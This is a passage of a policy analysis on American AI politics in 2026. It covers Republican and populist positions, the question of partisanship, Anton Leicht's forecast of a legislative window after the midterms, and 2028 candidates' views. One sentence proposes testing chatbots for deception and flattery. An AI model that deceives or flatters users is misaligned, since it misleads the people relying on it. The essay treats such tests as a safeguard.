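Celeste Maloy of Utah supports those limits anyway. She is the only Republican behind any of December's three main bills, and she defends states' freedom to go further. Her position combines an old Republican argument for states' rights with a much newer one for slowing an industry. Some of her colleagues may accept only the states' rights argument.

The populist critics are angrier at the companies. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) groups Sanders and Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, as critics of AI. The American Conservative argued in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) that a political response to AI was becoming urgent. Data centers have brought this view to people who don't read political magazines. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes politicians in both parties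 who fear that the industry will rob communities of their autonomy, and reports a similar revolt against AI-powered license plate cameras.

These Republicans might vote for an AI law, but Democrats cannot count on them as a faction. Gage found no super PAC money from this camp in 2026. A Republican who distrusts OpenAI may also distrust a new federal agency, especially one that a Democratic president could control from 2029.

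### Should AI safety belong to one party?

According to Gage, the safety groups think both parties have to take up the issue, while the populists want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.

A single party can quickly adopt a full program without trading parts of it away, and give voters a clear choice. The issue also seems to favor Democrats for now. According to Mills and Curi, a YouGov poll of nearly 1,500 people in September 2026 found that likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI. Bipartisan caution had produced no federal law by December 2026, so the populists can fairly question its value.

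But the other party may then reject the whole program, as Republicans did with climate policy. Democrats passed their main climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans repealed or cut back many of its tax credits. Even that law passed only because Democrats held the presidency and could use a budget bill to avoid the filibuster. A licensing system for AI models would probably not qualify for such a bill, because provisions in budget bills have to be mainly about money.

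AI is not yet very partisan. The YouGov poll found that most Americans across the political spectrum take the risks seriously, and Illinois's frontier safety law passed with votes from both parties. But voters often follow their party's leaders, so this could change within one campaign. Democratic message research may speed up that change. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey because the survey's last slide shows that it was meant to find AI messages that increase support for Democrats. A Republican senator who reads that slide has good reason to be wary of the next Democratic AI bill.

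The vote count in 2027 and 2028 favors the safety groups, because Democrats will need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster and then Trump's signature. A purely Democratic program could become law in 2029 at the earliest, and only if the party wins the presidency and keeps Congress. That is too late for people who expect dangerous AI within a year or two, but people who mainly worry about jobs and monopolies may think it is worth the wait.

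### The window after the midterms

In early 2026 the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the best time to legislate would come just after the midterms. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, divided the coming two years as follows:

- **Before the midterms**, Democrats would block compromises, because they wanted to campaign on the issue and could expect better terms in the next Congress.
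- **Early in 2027**, few members would still be content to do nothing, so a deal could pass.
- **From about late 2027**, presidential candidates would want to fight over AI, and a compromise would take the fight away from them.

Leicht feared that Congress, under pressure to act, would accept broad preemption of state laws in exchange for rules on minor harms. He advised safety advocates to tie their proposals to problems voters already cared about. A child safety law, for example, could require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots, which would also help with the same faults in more powerful models.

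Much of this has held up. Congress passed no frontier AI law before the midterms, Bores lost as Leicht expected, and the November results were too mixed up with the national swing to show what voters want on AI. Leicht also expected little policy of any kind before the election, but the White House began reviewing models and Illinois passed its audit law. Opinion in Congress has also shifted further than he foresaw. He thought a deal might include broad preemption, but none of December's main bills would displace stronger state laws.

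Leicht's timeline now looks optimistic, because candidates were already competing over AI by October 2026, a year before he expected the primaries to interfere. Legislating also takes time, even when both sides want a result. In 2007, the new Democratic Congress passed an energy law that included much stricter fuel economy standards for cars. President Bush, a Republican, signed it on December 19, after Democrats had dropped higher taxes on oil companies and a renewable electricity requirement. At that pace, an AI law would arrive in December 2027, when Leicht's window may already have closed.

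Democrats also have a reason to delay again, since the case for waiting until 2027 to get better terms now applies to waiting for a Democratic president. Trahan argues against this, writing that the risks "are not waiting for the next election" and that the next president will inherit whatever Congress has built. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told Hendrix that the interest in regulation after ChatGPT appeared lasted about six months. He saw another opening now, but thought its direction was "very much up for grabs".

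### Positions for 2028

Vice President JD Vance, the leading Republican contender, opposes heavy regulation but also distrusts AI companies. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when AI executives called for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse". He suspects that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Leicht had predicted that Trump would sign a bipartisan AI law because a veto would hurt Vance's campaign. But a veto might help Vance if he tells voters that such laws are a trick by big companies.

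Leicht expected rivals such as Ron DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri to attack Vance from the AI-skeptical side. DeSantis leaves the governor's office in January 2027, after which he can campaign on his AI record but can no longer add to it as governor.

Newsom has the longest record on AI among Democrats, and the most awkward. He signed SB 53 but vetoed SB 1047, so rivals can accuse him of doing too little and tech donors of doing too much. Leicht thought Newsom could not turn fully against AI without upsetting supporters in California. Khanna, whom Axios calls a presidential hopeful, offers a stricter alternative from the same state. Mills and Curi found that Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Jon Ossoff have all talked more about AI in recent months. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) already treats AI as a threshold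 issue, one on which a candidate needs an acceptable answer to be taken seriously.

Political groups are also trying to influence candidates' positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, which helped attack Republicans in the midterms, began a campaign in mid-November to shape the AI agenda before 2028, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

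Hashim and colleagues report that voters in Transformer's own poll for its series wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Voters may mean different things by a slowdown, so candidates could respond in very different ways. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on Election Day, in which 42 percent of registered voters called limiting AI data center construction very important or their most important issue. A president could satisfy many of them by stopping construction where it is unpopular, while companies kept training more capable models in their existing data centers.
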